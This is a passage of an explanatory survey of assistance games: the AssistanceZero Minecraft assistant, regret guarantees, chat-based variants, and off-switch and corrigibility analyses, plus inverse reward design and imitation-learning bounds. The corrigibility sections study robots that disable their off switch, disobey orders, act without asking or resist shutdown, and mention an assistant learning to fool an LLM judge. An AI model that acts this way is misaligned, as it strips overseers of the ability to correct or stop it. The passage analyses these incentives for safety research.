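Training repeats this over many houses. The network learns to choose the actions the search selected and to predict the rewards, houses and human actions that occurred. The assistant never has access to the plan while acting, but training uses the plan afterwards to correct its predictions. An additional penalty applies when the network's guesses about the goal move too far from its earlier ones, because without this penalty the network tended to overfit to the most recent houses.

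With the same model of the human that PPO had failed with, the new assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference to these results. The search apparently helped only by training the network, so the finished assistant doesn't need the extra computation.

### Eighteen recordings of people building

An assistant trained with a simulated human is useful only if real people behave like the simulated one. To build their models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses. The person worked alone in half of the sessions, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

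They compared eight models of three kinds. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses as well as possible, without the recordings. Three used behaviour cloning, each trained on a different selection of the recordings. The other three used piKL, which combines a clone with tree search so that the model plans ahead but prefers actions a person would be likely to take. The table gives results for both reinforcement learning models and for the versions of the other models trained on all 18 sessions. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts what people did when they built alone, so lower is better.

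| Model of the human | Cross-entropy | House built in 5 minutes | House built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Cloning with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The models that only maximised reward built more than twice as fast as people and predicted people's actions badly. The PPO version included some randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality, the assumption behind much of IRL, but this did not make it behave like a person. The clone predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding search corrected its speed and barely reduced its accuracy.

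Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with the search-and-cloning models generally did best. So eighteen recordings were enough to produce a useful training partner. The researchers had given each builder the plan, so the model didn't have to infer anyone's goals from those recordings.

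This approach trains only the assistant, one of the two players in the original game. The human model stays fixed, so it never learns to teach that particular assistant, and the assistant learns a best response to one kind of builder. Any teaching has to come from habits already in the recordings.

### Simulated and real builders

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the model that combined search with cloning on all the recordings. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict what a builder would do next without seeing the plan, as an autocomplete tool predicts code. The other started from that predictor and learned to imitate the experienced human helper.

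| Assistant | Human building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates the helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistants trained by imitation were at a disadvantage because only nine of the sessions included a helper to copy. AssistanceZero could practise on as many simulated houses as computing time allowed, which is the practical argument for the method, since recordings of expert help are scarce. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with training on human ratings of the assistant's behaviour, because it's hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

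They then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, the participants built it once alone, once with each of two AI assistants and once with an expert human, in varying order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. The participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

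Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It did this without being programmed to, because it treated the person's actions as evidence about the plan. A builder who breaks a block at the top of a wall probably wants the whole wall to be lower.

### What efficient learning can guarantee

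AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds a good assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues supplied guarantees for a simpler game, the repeated one-round game described earlier. They measure success by *assistance regret*. Over T rounds, it is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

where α is the share of the best result that the players aim for. Their 63% guarantee means that, with α at 1 − 1/e, this regret grows more slowly than T.

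The 63% figure comes from a coverage problem. Suppose a person may need any one of tools 1 to 6 and can press one of two buttons. The assistant has three boxes, containing tools {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and must decide which box to fetch for each button. The two smaller boxes together cover all six tools. Starting with the largest box leads to only five, because either of the others then adds just one tool. The best combination is easy to find here, but no known method finds it efficiently when there are hundreds of boxes and buttons.

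Good approximations are possible because each extra box adds less as the collection grows, a property called submodularity. For a problem like this one, the greedy rule of repeatedly adding the box that covers the most new tools always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that assistance games have the same structure, where the assistant's possible responses to each human action take the place of the boxes. Their algorithm is more complicated than the greedy rule because it also has to learn from experience.

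The covering problem also explains the upper limit. It is NP-hard to tell whether some choice of boxes covers everything or no choice covers much more than 63%. An efficient learner that guaranteed a larger share in every assistance game could be used to solve this problem. Such a learner can therefore exist only if RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

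This is a worst-case limit, so an algorithm can still find the optimum in games with helpful structure, as Lazarski and Fisac do when each goal has its own signal that doesn't reduce the reward. Assistants also won't necessarily lose 37% of the available reward in practice. The guarantee is only relative to the best pair of policies, which may itself be poor if there are too few signals to express what people want. An "efficient" algorithm's running time grows moderately with the number of preferences, which is still far too long when there are 10^400 of them. AssistanceZero avoids considering each one by predicting the house one position at a time, but it gives up any guarantee.

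The positive result also requires that the players' actions don't affect the sequence of preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider an adversary who chooses each preference after studying the players' past behaviour. With three possible preferences and only two signals, the adversary can limit their average payoff to one half, however long they play, when the best fixed pair would have earned at least two thirds. The guarantee also doesn't cover real people whose tastes change in response to an assistant, even though they aren't adversaries. Nor does it cover long tasks with a single lasting goal, such as building a house, which the researchers list as a question for future work.

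### Conversations as assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, the state would be the conversation so far, and θ would be a written description of a task that only the user can see. A second language model would play the user, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. At the end, a third would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could instead be a set of tests that the code has to pass, some of them hidden from the user as well as the assistant.

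An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation and not on how good a single reply looked. It would also gain less by misleading the simulated user, since that wouldn't change the judge's verdict. But the judge is a language model too, and an assistant might learn to fool it instead. Hidden tests are harder to exploit, although they cover only the requirements somebody thought to test.

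Several groups have since built parts of this proposal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) introduced *open-universe assistance games*, which drop the fixed list of goals because what people want from a chatbot is open-ended and can change during the conversation. The paper's method, GOOD, keeps a set of guesses about the user's goals in ordinary language and revises it during the dialogue. This makes the true goal less likely to be missing from the candidates, but the assistant can still consider only goals that the language model generates.

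*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) stays closer to the original game. It fixes a model of how the user talks, which turns the conversation into a POMDP, and lets either side end it. The assistant can question the user or act in an outside environment, and it weighs a question by the value of the information it would bring. The tests sensibly use simulated users that differ from the assistant's user model, because an assistant with a perfect model of its test user would look better than it is. But the simulated users and the user model are both prompted language models, so they may share mistakes that real users don't make.

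An assistant can also choose questions by how much the answers would reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses this measure because training on ordinary data rewards fluent questions whether or not the answers would be useful. But some answers may reduce uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do, such as the exact value of θ in the game with paperclips and staples. The method therefore has the assistant ask only when the answer should also improve what it does next with its tools.

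How much a question burdens the user varies between people and situations. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) states this burden as numerical costs in the prompt and trains a single model, through games between models, to maximise a reward that includes them. In the original CIRL game, these costs are part of the human's reward. In the 2025 method, a person has to specify that part of the objective, which is easier than writing down a whole reward function.

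Training with simulated conversations depends on the simulated user, just as the Minecraft assistant depended on its simulated builder. A language model trained to be helpful may simulate a user who is unrealistically helpful. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead trains models on the user's side of real conversations with chatbots. Each model receives a general description of what the user wants, without the details, and learns to write the opening message and the follow-ups, and when to end the conversation. Learning when to end it is important because real users typically leave without telling the assistant whether it has helped. In the game's terms, this is behaviour cloning of the human, with an inferred intent in place of the plan that the Minecraft builders could see. If the inferred intent is wrong, the model will learn the wrong connection between what people want and what they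 say.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids the problem by not inferring a goal. Its assistant learns to write the text that a person was almost certain to write anyway, such as routine code, and to stop when the next step becomes hard to predict. The person then reaches the next real decision sooner and makes it alone. Each training example uses the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. An assistant trained this way can't suggest a better design or notice that the user is about to make a predictable mistake.

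## Whether uncertainty about the objective makes a machine accept correction

The Minecraft assistant accepted small corrections to its walls. Turning a machine off is a more drastic correction, and the machine may have a reason to prevent it. Even without a survival instinct, a robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

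AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the standard definition, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, also forbids deceiving the programmers and requires the system to repair broken safety measures. Soares and colleagues tried to add this behaviour to a given reward function, but at best they could make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and turning itself off. Supporters of assistance games hope that a robot unsure of the reward will have a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

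### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth u to the human. As in any CIRL game, the two share the human's reward, but only the human knows u. The robot has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields u
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it, for u, or switch the robot off, for 0

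A human who decides correctly allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(u, 0), which is never less than u and never less than 0. Since this is true for every possible u, it is also true on average:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of u.

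Suppose the robot believes that u is 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Waiting is worth 3.2 more than acting, even though the robot thinks the action is probably good.

The gain exists only because the human's decision depends on u. If lightning stopped the robot 30% of the time regardless of u, the robot's expected payoff from leaving itself exposed would be 0.7 × 2.8, or about 2, instead of 2.8, so it would do better to protect itself.

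More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the robot's belief about the value of an action is a bell curve centred on 1. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.08 more than acting if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.40 more if it is 2.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting in the first example is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 8 × ε = 6 − 9.2ε

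The value of waiting falls below 2.8 once ε exceeds about 0.35, and the robot then prefers to act. A robot that is certain of the objective will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. If it is certain that u is 10, for example, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − ε), which is less whenever ε is above zero.

Sometimes people would want a machine not to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

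They also considered a noisily rational human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(u) is the probability that the human allows an action worth u, π′(u) is how fast that probability rises with u, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit that comes from the human's decisions depending on u, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random, independently of u.

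However, making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. A robot that ignores good evidence about what people want can't reliably choose a good action to propose, and this is a bigger problem when it has many actions to choose from. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

### Russell's case for uncertain machines

Russell sees the off-switch result as part of a larger argument about how to build AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks people can rarely specify objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory. He also thinks a capable machine with a fixed objective will acquire resources and defend itself against interference. He cites social media software that maximises clicks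 as a case where a harmful objective is already in use, and says it learns to make users more predictable.

He proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. Russell claims that, under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, a robot that solves such a game has non-negative value to people. He also claims that an uncertain robot has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off, and that it will generally avoid disturbing things whose value it doesn't know. Either non-negative quantity could be zero, so those two claims are weaker than they may sound. The open problems he lists include how to weigh the interests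 of many people and how to stop machines from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

The guarantee about the off switch rests on five premises:

- The robot and the human share the same reward.
- The robot is really uncertain about it.
- The human decides well.
- The robot's prior doesn't exclude the truth.
- The two can communicate freely, so asking costs nothing and the human knows whatever matters to the decision.

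Critics have questioned each of them.

### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if programmers make a mistake in the reward function. In one of his games, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a parameter θ that only the human knows. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates that the risky route is worth 2 or 54.

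The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as Russell's principles require. But it prefers the risky route at both values, so no order from the human can change its choice. It loses 50 in 5% of all games. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, more than the other 95% of games can make up. Letting the human order a shutdown along the way doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. An error in the prior would cause the same problem.

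Carey's alternative is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. The human can then order every robot to take the safe route and shut down any that takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. This works unless the robot can find a route where the order can't reach it. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robots shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing is better, but then even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button will make the robot avoid it.

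Adam Gleave replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. In his introduction to Freedman and Gleave (2022), *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, he adds that, as far as he knows, the inventors of CIRL never believed it would handle the errors Carey describes. That is fair to the inventors, but it doesn't answer Carey's main point that an off switch shouldn't depend on the reward model being right. People need the switch most when the rest of the design has failed. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify.

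### The price of obedience

A robot that always obeys will also obey bad orders. A driverless car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches to manual driving by accident. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* likewise defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on the situation.

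In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the human's reward parameters from them and decides each time whether to obey. They proved that the best possible robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational; otherwise, it gets more reward by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are right. The less rational the human, the more the robot eventually gains by being able to disobey, although it takes longer to learn because the orders are poorer evidence.

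All this assumes the robot has the right model. In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model omitted some of them obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct model, and still did better than a blindly obedient one.

A small example shows how missing features cause disobedience. Suppose the robot has three options, with values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, and the middle option is to stop. Whatever weights the robot puts on the features, at least one of the other two options is as good as stopping or better. If the person orders it to stop for a reason that neither feature captures, the robot will treat the order as a mistake.

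Milli and colleagues offer two partial remedies. One is to use the reward parameters that make the orders most probable, without a prior. A robot that does this follows the first order it receives whenever some reward would make that order the best choice, and a wrong value for the rationality parameter β doesn't change its actions. The other is a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking how often its own inference would have led it to follow a first order. If it wouldn't have done so nearly always, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. This improved results in the simulations with missing features and didn't worsen them in the others. Carey objects that a robot designed to detect some kinds of error will still be incorrigible when it has others.

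### After the machine has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that deference based on uncertainty will not last. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument and includes an exchange between him and Russell.

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about u. Suppose the robot has a fourth option, to disable the switch, learn u in some other way and then decide. If learning u is free and reliable, this option is worth 6 in the earlier example, the same as waiting for a perfect human and more than waiting for one who errs. If learning u reduces the payoff by c, the robot prefers this option whenever c is less than 9.2ε. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that other sources of information could create this incentive to disable the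 switch. Yudkowsky adds that a capable machine will foresee a time when it has nothing more to learn from people, and will resist being shut down before then.

People lose nothing by this if the machine ends up with the true reward, but it is dangerous otherwise. In the blog post's example, a machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to stop it by pointing out that it isn't sure about the colour, it asks them, learns that the answer is red, and has no further reason to listen.

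Russell answers that a machine could become certain of such a terrible objective only if its prior gave zero probability to everything better. He thinks that if the prior excludes the true reward but includes one that would give people 99.9% of what they want, people would still do far better than they could unaided. He also points out that "keep observing" is itself an action. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has the usual reason to ask.

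Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops looking for evidence once it expects that gathering more would lose more reward than it gains, which may happen long before it is certain of the objective. It will then maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. He expects this average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to write. Even a perfect rule would not make the machine accept correction, although the machine would then not need any.

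Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct. Skalse and Abate's results on misspecification give Yudkowsky's worry some support, since a slightly wrong model of human behaviour can lead to a badly wrong reward even with unlimited data, though only in the worst case. The arithmetic also supports Yudkowsky on the narrower question of the off switch, because the robot has a reason to defer only while the human knows something that the robot can't learn more easily or reliably elsewhere. Russell accepts in his essay that uncertainty no evidence can resolve has no effect on what a machine does, because the machine can plan with the average reward.

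### Repeated decisions and costly questions

Freedman and Gleave changed the other assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time. First, they extended the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other may be good. With 99 rounds left, it stays on and proposes the other action next. They could restore deference by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down", because a human who still chooses "shut down" is telling the robot that neither action is worth taking.

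Longer games also involve longer plans, which are harder for people to judge. If the robot expects people to make more mistakes, it has more reason to ignore their answers. It could ask about one small step at a time, but people would soon tire of a household robot that asked before picking up each mug.

Even a small penalty for asking a human can lead a robot to act without asking when it is nearly certain that an action is good. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth 10 and otherwise expects it to be worth −8, while not acting is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 9.82, and waiting for a human who always judges correctly has an expected value of 9.90, so the robot will act without asking if asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.08.

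Freedman and Gleave don't consider this fatal. In their examples, the robots that disobey typically pause, gather information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal the human rejected. Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. Calibration matters a great deal here, because Carey's faulty robot calculates that asking would gain it nothing.

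### What the human cannot see

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code for each. Not running it is worth 0.

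| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because agreeing gives an average reward of −1, while a person with version 2.0 should agree, for an average of 2. The pair then averages 1 over the four cases. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its reward.

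If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can communicate everything it has seen. The assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. This last case resembles the situation Yudkowsky describes.

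Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking. Extra communication can also reduce deference. In one constructed game, the assistant goes from always asking to almost never asking when one more message is added to the set it can choose from.

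Garber and colleagues argue that people might object to these policies, even though they earn more reward for the human, because a reward function may not capture everything the human wants. They leave open whether such cases are common in practice.

### Later results on the same incentives

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these models. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. It recommends against building AI systems on machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

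*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) generalises the game to several agents. A group of corrigible agents may not itself be corrigible, a problem that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond examine in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. For example, two rival countries might each have a system that would normally wait for approval. If each system predicts that the other will act first, waiting becomes a disadvantage and both may act without permission.

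*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits the reward into five separate parts instead of relying on uncertainty to produce deference. Deference and keeping the switch accessible are among the parts that outrank the task. The paper proves that an agent built this way is corrigible in the one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, and bounds the probability of violations over many steps when the agent has learned each part imperfectly. Christiano favours another approach, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes as training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown, in the hope that corrigibility will be stable once established.

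The off-switch results, old and new, show what an ideal player would do in a small game with known rules. They do not measure how trained AI systems respond to a shutdown order.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is uncertain about the objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to derive this uncertainty from a written reward function. A designer usually checks that the reward works in the situations they have in mind. The robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and give it little weight in situations the designer never considered.

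Suppose a designer programs a robot to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. The training map contains no lava, so the stated reward doesn't mention it. A robot that takes this reward literally may later drive straight through lava. Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the stated list of reward weights, w is a candidate for the intended list, and φ̃ is the list of average feature totals a robot following w̃ would collect in the training environment. The rationality parameter β measures how well the designer chooses rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about w.

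A robot in training never touches lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. The weight a candidate reward gives to lava is therefore multiplied by zero and has no effect on the probability, so the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It does learn about grass, because a designer who liked grass would probably have stated a different reward.

The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have stated. An approximation that needs less computation converts the stated reward into behaviour in the training environment, treats this behaviour as β expert demonstrations and runs maximum entropy IRL on them.

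The robot also needs a cautious way to plan. If lava is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or 5, its average value is 0, and a robot that plans with the average will cross it whenever that is shortest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled rewards from the robot's belief and chose the route that did best under the worst of them. This counts the lava as −5, so the robot goes around it. Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route looks safest. They got the best results by setting the average features from training to zero.

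"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one experiment, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In another, it had two sensors whose readings agreed throughout training, but on lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. In both experiments, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally.

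In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. It still avoided lava well when the designer's reward was based directly on those numbers. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The drawback of this caution is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. It would go around a pot of gold just as it goes around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The robot is unsure whether lava is good or bad, and in the off-switch game that kind of uncertainty makes asking worthwhile.

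The method can't protect against everything a designer leaves out, because the true reward, or something close to it, still has to be among the candidates. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wanted. The model also treats designers' errors as random, although real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

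*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) simplifies the designer's task by having them write a separate reward for each training environment. It then combines these rewards, treating each as independent evidence about a single true reward. If one of the environments contains lava, the reward written for it can provide evidence about how the robot should treat lava that the other rewards don't.

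## The shortage of expert demonstrations

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that somebody wrote down. Most of the other methods start from recordings of a person doing the task well, and a common objection is that they can scale only as far as the supply of recordings does. The argument has four premises:

1. A machine needs many demonstrations to learn a task.
2. Each demonstration uses an expert's time, which is expensive.
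3. Experts exist only for tasks that people already do well.
4. A reward inferred from a few examples is unreliable in new situations.

If all four are true, someone has to pay an expert to demonstrate every task, and to demonstrate it again whenever the surroundings change. A machine trained this way could also never do anything people can't.

### How many runs are enough

Feature matching depends on an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, which the learner gets by averaging over m recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng proved that the learner will come within ε of the expert's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

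m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,000 × 5.99, or about 12,000 runs. The largest possible total reward is 10 in this case, so ε = 1 allows a shortfall of a tenth of it.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its true value. It bounds the chance that the estimate for one feature is wrong by more than ε/(2√k). Adding up this bound over all the features and requiring the total to be at most δ gives m. If every estimate is that accurate, the whole list is within ε/2 of the truth, leaving ε/2 for the error of the matching algorithm. The number of states doesn't affect m, but halving ε requires four times as many runs.

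Abbeel and Ng used far fewer demonstrations than the formula gives. They used a single two-minute drive for each driving style. For their gridworld, with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives about 100,000 runs for a shortfall of a tenth, yet the learner came close to the expert after a few. The formula has to cover an expert whose runs vary as much as the features allow. If an expert drives much the same way every time, the feature averages can be estimated from much less driving, and a two-minute drive includes many encounters with other cars. The theorem gives a sufficient number of runs, so a learner may need fewer.

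### Errors that compound

Behaviour cloning provides a stronger argument for needing a lot of data. Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. If its mistakes didn't affect which states it reached, it would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. But a mistake can take the clone to a state the expert never visited, after which it may choose wrongly at every remaining step. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. If the task becomes twice as long, the error rate has to fall to a quarter of its previous value to keep the same bound.

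More demonstrations may not help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program trained to copy how a human player steers in a racing game. The track floats in space, and the program kept falling off. Recording more laps made no difference, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake.

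Their remedy was an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone on all of it and go back to step 2.

With one lap per round, the program almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its clone would get stuck at obstacles, however much data it had. A program trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck.

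DAgger guarantees that the extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows with T instead of T². If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the earlier T² bound.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened this contrast. They trained clones with the logarithmic loss, which is large when the clone gave the expert's action a low probability, and which is already standard for language models. Suppose there are n recorded runs, the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the clone comes from a set of |Π| policies that includes the expert's. If the expert never acts at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ the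 clone falls short of the expert by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not depend on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the clone loses at most 14% of R, whether a run takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The clone and the expert take the same actions and visit the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point in a run is therefore the same whether the clone or the expert is in control, and the data come from the expert's runs. The clone loses nothing on a run with no disagreement, and at most R on any other run.

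When every step can earn a reward, R grows with the length of the task, so the loss grows in proportion to length, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are easy to correct. Foster and colleagues also proved that access to the expert during training can't improve on this without further assumptions about the set of policies. But their result requires the set to contain the expert's policy. The racing game program was a linear function of a small image, so it probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering however long it trained. The guarantee is also weaker if the expert acts partly at random, and the loss may then shrink only with the square root of n.

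The clone must also be able to match the expert's actions exactly. It can do this when choosing between two roads, but hardly ever when setting a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and predictable and disturbances to the system die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the recordings alone, where the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings and produces a similarly smooth policy, including IRL with no further practice in the environment.

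One departure from that kind of policy that avoids the problem is *action chunking*, in which a robot commits to several actions before it looks again. Another is to collect recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations, in which case plain cloning works. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. However, Simchowitz and colleagues showed that if the system is unstable by itself, recordings confined to the expert's usual path aren't enough for any method. So the number of demonstrations a clone needs can be modest or impractically large, and its success often depends more on which situations they cover than on how many there are.

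### Counting corrections

A machine that works for the same person on many tasks doesn't need a demonstration of each. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split the reward into a known part specific to each task and an unknown part, θ, that stays the same across tasks. For a driverless car, the known part might reward parking in a space, and θ might penalise boxing in neighbouring cars. The machine proposes a plan for each task. The person demonstrates the best behaviour only if the plan's reward would fall short of the best possible by more than ε, and each demonstration counts as one mistake.

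The machine keeps track of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every θ still possible. It plans as though the θ at the centre were the true one. A correction shows that the person's behaviour beats the machine's plan under the true θ, although it doesn't under the central one. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the machine draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. Amin and colleagues proved that the number of mistakes is at most

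2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

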